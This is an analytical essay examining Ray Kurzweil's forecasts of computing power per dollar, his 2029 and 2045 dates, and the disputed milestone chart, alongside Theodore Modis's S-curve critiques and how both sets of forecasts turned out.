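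Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, or 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, around 2023, and that the same power would cost one cent around 2037. He expected the combined power of 10 billion brains, or 2 × 10^26 calculations per second, to cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059. The formula gives all four dates, and it passes the one-brain level late in 2023.

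In 2005 Kurzweil lowered his estimate for the brain to 10^16 calculations per second, which makes the projected date less than a year earlier. He thought that simulating every neuron and connection in detail might take 10^19 calculations per second, which the formula reaches in 2031.

Kurzweil's dates, especially the later ones, depend more on the shape of the curve than on the threshold. If the doubling time had stayed at the formula's value for 2000, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing around 2028, only five years later than he forecast, but 10 billion brains' worth around 2068, almost twenty years later than forecast.

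Kurzweil was not always consistent about the first date. Elsewhere in the 2001 essay he wrote that personal computers would match the brain by around 2020. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives 2020 again, with the lower threshold of 10^16, but his formula gives only 1.1 × 10^15 for that year. He thought human-level intelligence would also require the right software, which he expected researchers to find by scanning the brain and working out its methods.

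### What $1,000 bought in 2023

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was close. In 2005 he expected them to reach 10^16 calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

His forecast for $1,000 machines is harder to check because a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Scientific programs often need 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks can often use 8, and a chip can do many more 8-bit calculations per second. The 8-bit speeds suit Kurzweil's forecast better because his projections for the years after 2000 assumed hardware specialized for neural networks. He expected such hardware to be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than ordinary processors.

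A post on the forum LessWrong, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), defended Kurzweil's curve with a list of current chips. A commenter pointed out that the list mixed different kinds of speed, and the table below uses the corrected figures. It leaves out the higher "sparse" speeds that chipmakers also advertise, which a chip reaches only when many of the numbers are zeros it can skip.

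| Chip | Number format | Calculations per second for $1,000 | How far below 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 | 48 times |
| Google TPU v5e (estimated price) | 8-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 | 240 times |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 6.5 × 10^13 | 310 times |
| AMD RX 7600 | 32-bit | 8.0 × 10^13 | 250 times |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 390 times |

The best of these, a graphics card for gamers, provided about a fiftieth of the computing power that Kurzweil had forecast for the money. Using his later threshold of 10^16 would halve the gap, and adjusting for inflation since 2001 would reduce it by a further factor of about 1.7. But these prices cover only the chip or card, not a whole computer, and the speeds are theoretical maximums.

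The error looks smaller when measured in years. Kurzweil's formula reaches 4.1 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2018, so the best card in 2023 was about five years behind schedule. The gap then grew. Nvidia's next top gaming card, the RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 for $1,999 and could do about 838 trillion 8-bit calculations per second. That is 4.2 × 10^14 for $1,000, almost the same as its predecessor. Using a 4-bit format doubles that figure, but the formula had reached 5 × 10^16 by then.

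Kurzweil's forecast was still more accurate than assuming that computing power per dollar would double every two years. Starting from his figure for 2000, that assumption gives 7 × 10^12 for 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the best 8-bit result lies about halfway between that figure and Kurzweil's forecast. The 32-bit results lie closer to the two-year-doubling figure, so part of his advantage comes from the move to lower-precision numbers. Moravec, by contrast, had underestimated progress.

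The LessWrong post was more favorable, adding the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's chart and concluding that the trend had continued "essentially unabated". But the card's value of 8.0 × 10^13 is about 1/130 of what Kurzweil's formula gives for 2023, a gap that is easy to miss on his logarithmic chart.

The post also gave a reason to trust the longer trend. Recent estimates that computing power per dollar doubles every two to three years cover only one paradigm, graphics processors, whose S-curve may be flattening, and a new paradigm could restore the old acceleration. Anyone who had used a plain exponential to forecast a decade ahead during the past century would have guessed too low. By 2030, the post projected roughly a tenfold improvement from a plain exponential and closer to a thousandfold from Kurzweil's kind of curve.

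That argument depends on a new paradigm replacing the old one in time. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over during the 2010s, but all the chips in the table are still integrated circuits, his fifth paradigm. Their makers kept increasing computing power per dollar, though not as fast as his formula required.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also claimed that people would experience about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate in 2000. He based this figure on his estimate that the rate of paradigm shifts in technology as a whole was doubling every ten years, not on the computing chart. He supported that estimate with a much-disputed chart of milestones in evolution and history.

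Kurzweil seems to have counted each decade at the rate of progress it reaches by its end. The 2000s then contribute 20 years of progress (10 × 2), the 2010s contribute 40, and the 2090s contribute 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same rule gives two other figures that Kurzweil used, 100 years of progress in the first 25 years of the twenty-first century and 20 years in the whole of the twentieth.

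If the rate rises smoothly instead of jumping every ten years, the total is

∫ 2^(t/10) dt from 0 to 100 ≈ 14,800 years

Under Kurzweil's law, the rate of progress doubles ten times from one century to the next, so the twenty-first century would have about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.

Kurzweil predicted that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000, half of it in the last decade. *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, instead described the next 90 years as equivalent to the last 10,000 and the next 100 as equivalent to the last 20,000. That is a much weaker claim, because by Kurzweil's account progress was far slower than in 2000 for most of the past 20,000 years.

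A "year of progress" makes sense only if progress is a single quantity that people can add up. Kurzweil measured progress by how long a paradigm shift takes, which he put at a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. If a shift took five years in 2000, his projection implies about 4,000 shifts in the twenty-first century, with a new one about every two days by 2100. The total depends on what counts as a paradigm shift, and a simple count gives the World Wide Web as much weight as the printing press.

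Kurzweil's estimates imply that computing power is a poor measure of progress, if progress means the rate of paradigm shifts. He believed that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, while the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every ten years. Over a decade, then, computing power per dollar would grow about a thousandfold while the rate of progress only doubled.

### The dates 2029 and 2045

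In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so quickly and deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected human-level machine intelligence to come first, in 2029, the same date he gave in his 1999 book. He predicted that supercomputers would have the hardware for it by 2010 and personal computers by 2020, and that researchers would have good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that judges can't tell it from a person.

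Kurzweil based his date for the Singularity, 2045, on a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from the book. He expected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, each year's new hardware would perform at least 10^26 calculations per second, about as many as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, making a year's new hardware a billion times as powerful as all human brains. He thought that only this later stage would transform human abilities deeply enough to count as the Singularity.

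AI Impacts found no clear reason for Kurzweil to require new hardware equal to a billion times all human brains. If hardware equal to all human brains were enough, the same calculation would put the Singularity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil also compared one year's production of hardware with all existing brains, but AI Impacts considers this a minor problem because computers last only a few years. More seriously, he never measured software progress in a way that shows whether the software would be ready in time.

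His hardware figures also conflict. The appendix to the same book gives 2049, not the mid-2040s, as the year when $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second. In his 2005 questions and answers, he expected $1,000 to buy about a thousand times the brain's power by 2030. That is 10^19 calculations per second, a hundred times his figure for the early 2030s. The 2045 date is therefore less exact than the curves behind it suggest.

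In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) kept both dates but changed the curve. The new chart starts in 1939, with the first programmable computers, and he describes the trend on its logarithmic scale as a "roughly straight line" instead of an upward curve. He now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. He also narrows the law to a tendency of information technologies to become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design.

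Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. His old formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times, some twenty times more. The new book's figures do show some acceleration, since they imply that the average doubling time fell from about 20 months between 1959 and 2005 to about 16 months between 2005 and 2023. But under the old formula, the doubling time would have been about a year after 2005 and would have kept getting shorter.

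If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months from the best 8-bit result of 2023, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second in about 2073, not in 2045 as Kurzweil predicted. According to the NZ Herald, Kurzweil nevertheless told a reporter in 2024 that the line on his chart showed why the Singularity was only 20 years away.

Kurzweil's description of the Singularity had also changed. In 2005 he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. In the 2024 book he predicted that people would connect their brains to computers and expand their minds many millions of times by 2045. By his 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power, expanding one mind a millionfold would take about 10^22 calculations per second, one ten-thousandth of the 10^26 that $1,000 would buy in his original calculation.

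Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 2029 has held up better than his hardware curve. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected it around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his date of 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026. Forecasters moved toward his date even as computing power per dollar fell behind his formula, so their agreement does not support the calculation behind it.

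## The paradigm-shift chart and the dispute over its data, 2001 to 2006

Kurzweil claimed that the rate of paradigm shifts across all of technology was doubling every ten years, which data on computers alone could not support. In 2005 he published a chart, "Countdown to Singularity", that puts the evolution of life and the history of technology on a single line.

Each point on the chart is a milestone. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and time runs from left to right toward the present. The origin of life is at the top left, some two billion years before the first complex cells. Later points include the first mammals, upright walking, agriculture, writing, printing and the telephone. The last point is the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The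 points lie close to a straight line that slopes down to the right.

Kurzweil took the slope as proof of acceleration. If milestones had come at a steady rate, say one every thousand years, all the points would be at the same height. But Kurzweil (2006) said in a talk that the first shift took billions of years. By his count, recent ones took only years or decades.

### Where the milestones came from

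Kurzweil chose the events on this chart himself. To show that the line did not depend on his choices, he printed a second chart that combined fifteen lists of milestones. Nearly all of the lists came from earlier work by his critic Theodore Modis.

Modis had begun with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the selection might be biased, so he looked for lists by other people. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) used twelve, including those from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis added a thirteenth of his own and grouped the lists' 302 entries into 28 "canonical" milestones.

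He added his own list partly because the others had little on the twentieth century. Only Sagan's reached it, with a single entry for modern science and technology. The museum's list ended with Columbus, and the *Britannica* list had nothing between the arrival of modern humans, 100,000 years ago, and the present. The outside lists therefore provide very little data on the last hundred years, the part of the chart that matters most for a forecast.

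For his version, Kurzweil added a list by Richard Coren, which Modis had used as a cross-check, and another from a 2003 article by Modis. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) pointed out that the 2003 list was an average of thirteen of the others. Two more lists were not independent either, because Boyer had sent his without dates, which Modis filled in, and Modis had compiled his own after studying the rest. That left twelve independent lists, and Modis considered some of those weak, including one from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

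Kurzweil's endnotes contain further mistakes. He wrote that Modis had compiled thirteen independent lists, but he named Coren's as one of them and left out Modis's own. He also gave the number of entries as 203 instead of 302. Modis complained that Kurzweil had neither checked the data nor estimated the uncertainties. The complaint was a little harsh, because in the endnotes Kurzweil repeated Modis's own warnings about errors and pointed out that Modis's date for the dinosaurs' extinction was too recent.

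Errors in individual dates have little effect on the chart. In Modis's data, modern humans appear 15,000 years ago in the museum's list and 100,000 years ago in the *Britannica* list. That is a large disagreement, but it is less than one order of magnitude on a chart that covers about ten.

### An invention every week

The blogger Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil that computers would become truly intelligent but objected to the chart. In *The Singularity*, a September 2005 post for Washington Monthly, he complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before the book came out. Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. On that evidence, he wrote, the Singularity should be imminent, not 40 years away.

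Kurzweil replied by email that it is not valid to extend a line on a log-log plot. Such a plot cannot show the future, because its time axis counts backward from the present in powers of ten and never reaches zero. He said its only purpose was to show that change had sped up in the past. To extend a trend, a forecaster should use an ordinary time axis and check that nothing will stop the growth. Kurzweil's chart of computing power per dollar has an ordinary time axis, so Drum's objection does not apply to it.

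Drum's accusation of cheating was too strong. A milestone cannot be plotted until the next one has happened, so any such chart must stop some time before the present. His figure of one week also depends on where he stopped the line. If an event happened a month ago and the next one has already happened, the gap between them is at most a month. If Drum had extended the line to the previous day, it would have shown inventions arriving hours apart.

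Kurzweil's reply did not fully answer Drum, who had extended the line over thirty years that had already passed, not into the future. If the line described how often major inventions arrive, it should have held for those years too.

Modis's data lead to the same absurdity without a logarithmic time axis. He assumed that the amount of change each milestone brought was inversely proportional to the wait for the next, numbered the milestones in order, and fitted an exponential to the amounts of change. The fit implied future waits of 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3 years, 1.4 years and so on. Each wait is a little under half the one before, so they add up to about 26 years, and every future milestone would arrive within that time. Modis rejected this result and preferred an S-curve.

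About twenty years later, Modis also judged that the exponential had failed as a forecast. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, he wrote that it had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, later counted AI as the latest milestone, about as important as the Internet. Forecasts of this kind are hard to score because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone, often years afterward.

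Kurzweil had better evidence in another chart, which has an ordinary time axis and shows how long new communication technologies took to spread. According to his 2006 talk, the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of the US population and the Web took seven years. The telephone dates from 1876 and the Web from about 1990, so the adoption time halved roughly every 40 years. Adoption did accelerate, but much more slowly than a doubling every ten years.

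Even this chart is biased toward recent technologies that spread quickly. An invention from 1990 could appear in a 2005 book only if it had spread within 15 years, which excluded slower inventions from the same period. The Web spread in well under 15 years, so the bias may not explain the whole trend.

### How steady change can look like acceleration

A straight line like the one on Kurzweil's log-log plot can also appear when the pace of change has been constant, so the plot does not prove his fallback claim that change accelerated in the past.

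Part of the reason is arithmetic. If an event happened 1,000 years ago and the next event has already happened, the gap between them cannot be longer than 1,000 years. Every point must therefore lie on or below the diagonal where the gap equals the event's age. A point can be far below the diagonal only if the next event came relatively soon. If a point is one order of magnitude below, the next event came after a tenth of the time between the first event and the present.

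That rarely happens when a short list covers an enormous span of time. Modis's 28 milestones run from 15.5 billion years ago to 5 years ago. To cover that range in 27 steps, each milestone must on average be about 2.2 times as old as the next, so the average gap between two milestones is a little over half the age of the older one. The table shows some of the milestones, with the dates Modis printed in 2012, counted back from 2000.

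| Milestone | Years ago | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4.0 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% |
| First multicellular life | 1.0 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First flowering plants | 130 million | 75 million | 58% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Modern humans | 106,000 | 70,200 | 66% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
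| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Across the whole set, the gap is between 35 and 90 percent of the age, so the vertical axis nearly repeats the horizontal one. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter on Kurzweil by the science writer Adam Becker, describes the chart as a linear countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend.

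The limit on the gaps does not by itself produce a sloping straight line, since evenly spaced events would also obey it but form a horizontal line. How people choose which events to list may explain the rest, because they know the recent past in more detail and tend to divide it more finely.

In a hypothetical town, exactly one notable event has happened every year for a thousand years. In 2000 a historian lists the events of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years earlier, and so on, so the list gets sparser further back. Another historian made a list by the same rule in 1800.

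| Years before the list | Event listed in 2000 | Event listed in 1800 | Years to next listed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1488 | 1288 | 256 |
| 256 | 1744 | 1544 | 128 |
| 128 | 1872 | 1672 | 64 |
| 64 | 1936 | 1736 | 32 |
| 32 | 1968 | 1768 | 16 |
| 16 | 1984 | 1784 | 8 |
| 8 | 1992 | 1792 | 4 |
| 4 | 1996 | 1796 | 2 |
| 2 | 1998 | 1798 | 1 |

Every gap is exactly half the event's age, so both lists form straight lines on a log-log plot, although the pace of events in the town has never changed. Anyone who extended the first line to the past week would conclude that notable events now come days apart. Extending the second line would lead to the same conclusion about 1800. For the years from 1672 to 1799, the earlier historian listed eight events and the later one listed only the event of 1744.

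The historians need not follow such a strict rule. Suppose that notable events happen at a steady rate of r a year, and that the chance of an event appearing on a list is c/s, where s is its age in years and c is a constant. The expected number of listed events between a and 2a years ago is then

r · c · ∫ ds/s from a to 2a = r · c · ln 2

The answer does not depend on a, so the list will have about as many events from 10 to 20 years ago as from 10 million to 20 million years ago. The typical gap between events therefore grows in proportion to their age. Individual points will scatter around the line, as they do on Kurzweil's chart.

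A list of real events can do the same. Someone in 1800 might have chosen the printing press (about 1450), Newton's *Principia* (1687), Watt's improved steam engine (1769), the first balloon flights (1783) and the smallpox vaccine (1796). The gaps are 237, 82, 14 and 13 years, each between 45 and 76 percent of the earlier event's age in 1800. These gaps fit the pattern of Modis's milestones, but the line leads to 1800. Between the Renaissance and modern physics, Modis's own set has only one milestone, a cluster of industrial and political revolutions.

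Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, made this argument in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his blog The Technium. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have shown the Singularity happening that year. Kelly overstated the point when he said that every log-log graph behaves this way, because a complete record of the imaginary town's events would form a horizontal line.

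Kelly also argued that an exponential looks equally steep wherever one stops drawing it, so the Singularity is always near and the idea is meaningless. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that the curve looks the same everywhere but said that its effects differ. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 connected computers, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looked identical on a logarithmic graph but had far greater consequences. This is a good answer for things people can count, such as computers, but not for the milestone chart, which has no such quantity on either axis. About that chart, Kurzweil only repeated that Drum's extension was "utterly invalid".

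The chart has the same mathematical form as the 1960 population forecast. If the gaps between milestones are proportional to their age, the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at the date from which the ages are counted. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated the corresponding date from their data, but on Kurzweil's chart it is the present because the horizontal axis measures time before the present.

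The chart also cannot establish Kurzweil's ten-year doubling time. On a line parallel to the diagonal, the rate doubles whenever the time to the present halves. The rate would have taken 50 years to double from a century ago, and ten years from 20 years ago. A reader can therefore get almost any doubling time by choosing the starting date.

### What agreement among the lists can show

Kurzweil's best defense was that people with different interests had made the lists for different purposes, and the lists still formed much the same line. He expected them to disagree about dates and events, which would thicken the line without changing its direction. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that he picked events to fit his theory, because his own taste cannot explain the pattern even with only twelve independent lists.

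Averaging the lists does not answer the objection about memory. Suppose each list has its own error and an error shared by all the lists. Averaging fifteen independent lists would reduce the typical individual error to about a quarter, because that error shrinks with the square root of the number of lists, but the shared error would stay the same size. Kurzweil says his sources date from the 1980s and 1990s, so they would share any error that comes from looking back from that period.

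Sagan's list shows how this can happen. His "cosmic calendar" compresses the history of the universe, taken as 15 billion years, into one year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Sagan listed roughly one event per calendar day from the first worms to the first hominids, and roughly one per second for the last 4,800 years. Modis noticed that the format seemed to be driving the choice of events. The gaps between events are nearly constant within each of these stretches, so each stretch would appear as a horizontal line on Kurzweil's chart. Much of the apparent acceleration comes between the two stretches, as Sagan moves from days to hours, minutes and seconds.

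The canonical milestones, which Kurzweil presented as the same trend with the noise removed, have a similar weakness. Modis found them by sorting the 302 entries into time periods that grew longer further back, chosen so that each contained one cluster. Periods that lengthen by a roughly constant factor will produce milestones whose spacing grows by about the same factor, and therefore a nearly straight line. Modis said the clusters had suggested these periods to him, so he did not simply impose the pattern, but the line does not independently confirm the trend either.

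Modis himself later suggested that there might have been no acceleration. He thought that the fading of distant events from collective memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

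Change may still have accelerated. Life on Earth was microscopic for a very long time, and a person born in 1900 probably saw more new technology than one born in 900. But evidence of older events is lost, as well as memory of them, because older rocks are scarcer and microbes leave few fossils. Real acceleration and lost evidence would both cluster the milestones near the present, so the chart cannot distinguish between them.

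Historians could test the explanation by comparing lists that people made in different centuries. If the events on each list cluster near the date it was made, much of the acceleration comes from the list makers' choices. Forecasters can also avoid the problem by measuring something whose unit stays the same, such as calculations per second, which applies equally to machines from 1950 and 2000.

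## S-curves and the charge of pseudo-science, 2000 to 2013

Theodore Modis collected most of the milestone data that Kurzweil used. In his 2012 chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he described *The Singularity Is Near* as one of the most serious publications on its subject, but he thought that Kurzweil and his followers were indulging in "some sort of pseudo-science". In his view, they tended to neglect four scientific habits: concentrating on natural laws, defining terms precisely, checking data carefully and estimating uncertainties.

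The charge of pseudo-science concerns Kurzweil's method, so it could be fair even if his dates turn out to be right. Parts of it were fair. He gave the years 2029 and 2045 without margins of error, and he made mistakes in describing Modis's data. His definition of the Singularity also shifted. In 2005 he defined it by the speed and depth of technological change, but in a reply printed with Modis's chapter, he defined it as a time when people greatly enhance their intelligence by merging with technology.

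Modis's own work had met similar suspicion. When the BBC considered a program on the subject for its science series *Horizon*, it found even his articles "too speculative".

### The argument for a nearby ceiling

The natural law Modis had in mind was logistic growth. He held that all natural growth, even in the sales of a new product, follows an S-curve, and that apparent exponentials are S-curves at an early stage. At about 13 percent of the ceiling, the gap between an S-curve and an exponential is 15 percent. Modis thought this gap was impossible to miss, so he put the ceiling at roughly seven times the level where the difference becomes obvious.

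If the data have not started to bend, however, growth may have reached only 1 percent of its ceiling, or a thousandth of 1 percent. The calculation therefore gives a minimum for the growth still to come, and Modis needed another argument for a maximum. He argued that nothing can seriously affect society before it has completed about 10 percent of its growth, just as a tree seedling is still vulnerable to rabbits. In his examples, the serious effects began at between 7 and 13 percent. Cars, for instance, had replaced nearly all horses by the early 1930s, when cumulative US oil production was 7 percent of the ceiling he had fitted. He concluded that a trend already changing society could grow at most about fourteenfold.

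Computing is a clear exception. Intel's Pentium processor of 1993 had about 3.1 million transistors, and by then computers had already changed how offices and banks worked. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion. If Modis's rule were correct, growth should have stopped long before the number of transistors had increased a thousandfold.

Modis's statistical criticism was better. Kurzweil had fitted an exponential to US gross domestic product (GDP) and cited a high correlation as evidence of a good fit. Modis pointed out that correlation is a poor test, because two straight lines with completely different slopes are perfectly correlated. Correlation can also be high when one series is curved. The squares of the numbers from 0 to 10 lie on a parabola, yet their correlation with the numbers themselves is 0.96.

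Modis instead used chi-square, which adds up the squared gaps between the data and a curve, usually after dividing each gap by the expected error. A lower number means a better fit. The S-curve scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250, so he concluded that US growth was no longer exponential.

The exponential fitted worse, but that is weak evidence for a ceiling. An S-curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best S-curve can never fit worse than the best exponential. Modis did not state the error he assumed for each year's GDP. Under the usual definition of the score, a good fit to some 80 yearly figures would score around 80, so neither curve fitted well. His data also ended soon after the deep recession of 2008 and 2009, which would have pulled the end of any fitted curve downward.

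Modis's population forecasts show how much an S-curve's ceiling can depend on the years chosen. He fitted one S-curve to data from 1900 to 2009, and it levels off on a chart that ends at 10 billion people. He fitted another to data from the time of Christ to 2000 and got a ceiling of 1,750 billion, reached around the year 2700. He gave the second figure a margin of error of 75 percent either way, but even the low end is more than 40 times the top of the first chart. Modis suggested that both could be right if new S-curves follow the present one. In that case, a forecaster cannot tell from a good fit to one S-curve where growth will finally stop.

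### Do successive S-curves level off?

Kurzweil had already allowed for S-curves in his theory, since he expected a new method to take over each time an old one levels off. Modis answered that successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve, which he called the envelope. His examples were the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, in three waves.

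Simple arithmetic shows when each of them would be right. Suppose a new method arrives every T years and raises the limit on performance by a factor of k. Performance then follows roughly

x = A · k^(t/T)

which is exponential growth at the rate (ln k)/T. If k shrinks toward 1 with each new method, the total levels off instead, as Modis expected.

Imagine two technologies in which the first two replacements each raise the limit tenfold. In one, the next three do the same, for a total gain of 100,000 times. In the other, the next three raise it by factors of 5, 2 and 1.2, for a total gain of 1,200 times. After two replacements, nobody could tell from the curves which technology had more growth ahead.

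The number of stable elements is limited, and Italy has room for only so many railways. These examples from Modis don't show whether computing is near a comparable limit, which is a question for physicists and engineers.

One of Modis's own S-curves later gave Kurzweil some support. Modis had found that cumulative US oil production closely followed an S-curve, which implied that yearly production would keep falling after its peak. Production fell from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 5 million in 2008. Then producers began using hydraulic fracturing to extract oil from shale on a large scale, and by 2024 production had risen to about 13 million barrels a day. The new period of growth doesn't guarantee another, but it shows that an S-curve based on an old method can badly underestimate later growth from a new one.

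In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil called the envelope irrelevant and objected to most of the examples. He wrote that his law covers the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, not GDP, car accidents or AIDS. He argued that even the number of transistors on a chip belongs to only one paradigm, and that the number of Internet users will stop growing when everyone is online. He considered calculations per second per constant dollar the right measure for computing, and said that trend was speeding up.

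This was a reasonable answer on transistors and Internet users, but less so on GDP, because Kurzweil had included a GDP chart in his own book. In his 2001 essay he had also applied the law to evolution and to technology in general. The narrower version is easier to defend, but it risks being circular. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, wrote that a technology becomes subject to the law once it becomes an information technology, and that medicine had just done so. Razors, which had gone from one blade to two to four, had not become one. Unless someone defines "information technology" in advance, a believer can excuse any trend that slows by saying that the technology involved never qualified.

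Kurzweil and Modis agreed that growth in computing would eventually end, but they disagreed about how far it could go. Kurzweil calculated from the physics of computation that computing power per dollar could still grow by a factor of trillions, and he expected to reach the limits late in the twenty-first century. Modis thought improvement would stop much sooner, partly because buyers would lose interest, as they had in ever-faster cars and ever-thinner pocket calculators. If computing power per dollar doubled every 16 months, the average Kurzweil later reported for 2005 to 2023, it grew about 300-fold in the eleven years after their exchange, far beyond Modis's fourteenfold limit. However, the trend did not speed up as Kurzweil's old formula required.

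### How Modis's own forecasts turned out

Modis made forecasts specific enough to check.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | At most 8 times the 2012 level, or about 25 billion | 92 billion on Apple's M3 Max in 2023 |
| Internet users in the United States | Had stopped growing at 72% of the population | More than 90% |
| Internet users in the European Union | Little growth above 67% | More than 90% |
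| Internet users elsewhere | 33% after ten years | About 70% in 2025 |
| US economic growth | Slowing progressively from 2013 | 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.8% from 2000 to 2012 |
| AIDS deaths in the United States (forecast from data up to 1988) | Leveling off at 2.3% of all deaths by the late 1990s | Leveled off near there by 1995, then fell |

The transistor forecast started from Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips. Three doublings would multiply the transistor count by eight, but Modis expected progress to slow gradually, so he forecast a total gain of less than eightfold. Apple's chip has nearly four times his maximum count, although the comparison is not exact because it includes a large graphics processor, which the Intel chips on Modis's chart mostly lacked. Doubling every two years from Poulson's 3.1 billion would have given about 140 billion by late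 2023, so the plain exponential was closer than Modis's forecast.

The Internet forecast was further off. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that about 6 billion people were online in 2025. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union was online, so was about 70 percent of the rest of the world. Modis expected a second wave from Africa, China and India, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Instead, the number of users worldwide rose from about 2.4 billion in 2012 to more than 4 billion in 2019.

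Modis's economic forecast was partly right. The US economy has grown more slowly since 2012 than it did in the 1990s, when it averaged more than 3 percent a year. But he put the midpoint of his S-curve around 2013, after which the yearly gain in GDP should shrink in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Instead, the gain rose from an average of about $280 billion a year between 2000 and 2012 to about $490 billion a year between 2012 and 2024, measured in 2017 prices.

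Modis also used the time between new versions of a technology to estimate how close it was to its limit. In his model, the intervals are longest at the midpoint of the envelope and then shrink. He suggested that a worker who loads computers onto trucks might notice the product names changing three times as often as before and deduce that the technology was 87 percent exhausted. Modis took Windows XP, which Microsoft replaced after more than five years, as the midpoint for Windows, and expected that technology to reach its end by the late 2020s. But Microsoft released Windows 10 in 2015 and took more than six years to follow it with Windows 11. The method works only if the longest interval has already passed, which nobody can know at the time.

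The AIDS forecast was an impressive success, since many people in the 1980s feared that the disease would keep spreading exponentially. Modis credited society with an unconscious ability to restrain dangerous trends. He also cited road deaths, which had stayed near 24 a year per 100,000 Americans since the 1920s. The rate later fell to about 12. He attributed the decline after 1980 to people flying instead of driving, but by 2023 Americans were driving about twice as many miles as in 1980.

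Modis was more careful than Kurzweil about some uncertainties. He gave error bars for his milestones and a margin for the long-run population ceiling, but none for the transistor, Internet or GDP forecasts. He also extrapolated further than Kurzweil ever had, concluding from the symmetry of an S-curve fitted to 28 milestones that the universe would end in roughly 15 billion years. The same fit put the next milestone in 2033, but by 2025 he was already counting AI as a milestone. By his own four standards, Modis's S-curves had some of the weaknesses he found in Kurzweil's exponentials. He also made Kurzweil's basic mistake of treating a familiar shape as a law that had to continue.

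### Selected trends and slow software

Other critics objected to Kurzweil's choice of trends. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether Kurzweil was picking points that fitted the curves he wanted. He said a pessimist could do the same for space exploration by starting with Sputnik and the Moon landings and ending with the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s. He added that dinosaurs grew larger for a long time but never became as big as the universe. He also recalled that in 1966 *Time* magazine had extrapolated rising productivity to predict that no American would need to work by 2000. *Time* was right that productivity would keep rising but wrong about the effect, since people went on working.

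The philosopher Alfred Nordmann questioned whether technology as a whole was accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, cars, airplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power arrive, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent during her lifetime. He had mostly seen the growth of computing. One reader replied with a long list of inventions since 1957, from heart pacemakers to satellite navigation, and another noted that Nordmann's comparison also depended on which inventions he chose. Neither list can settle the question because there is no common unit for measuring the inventions.

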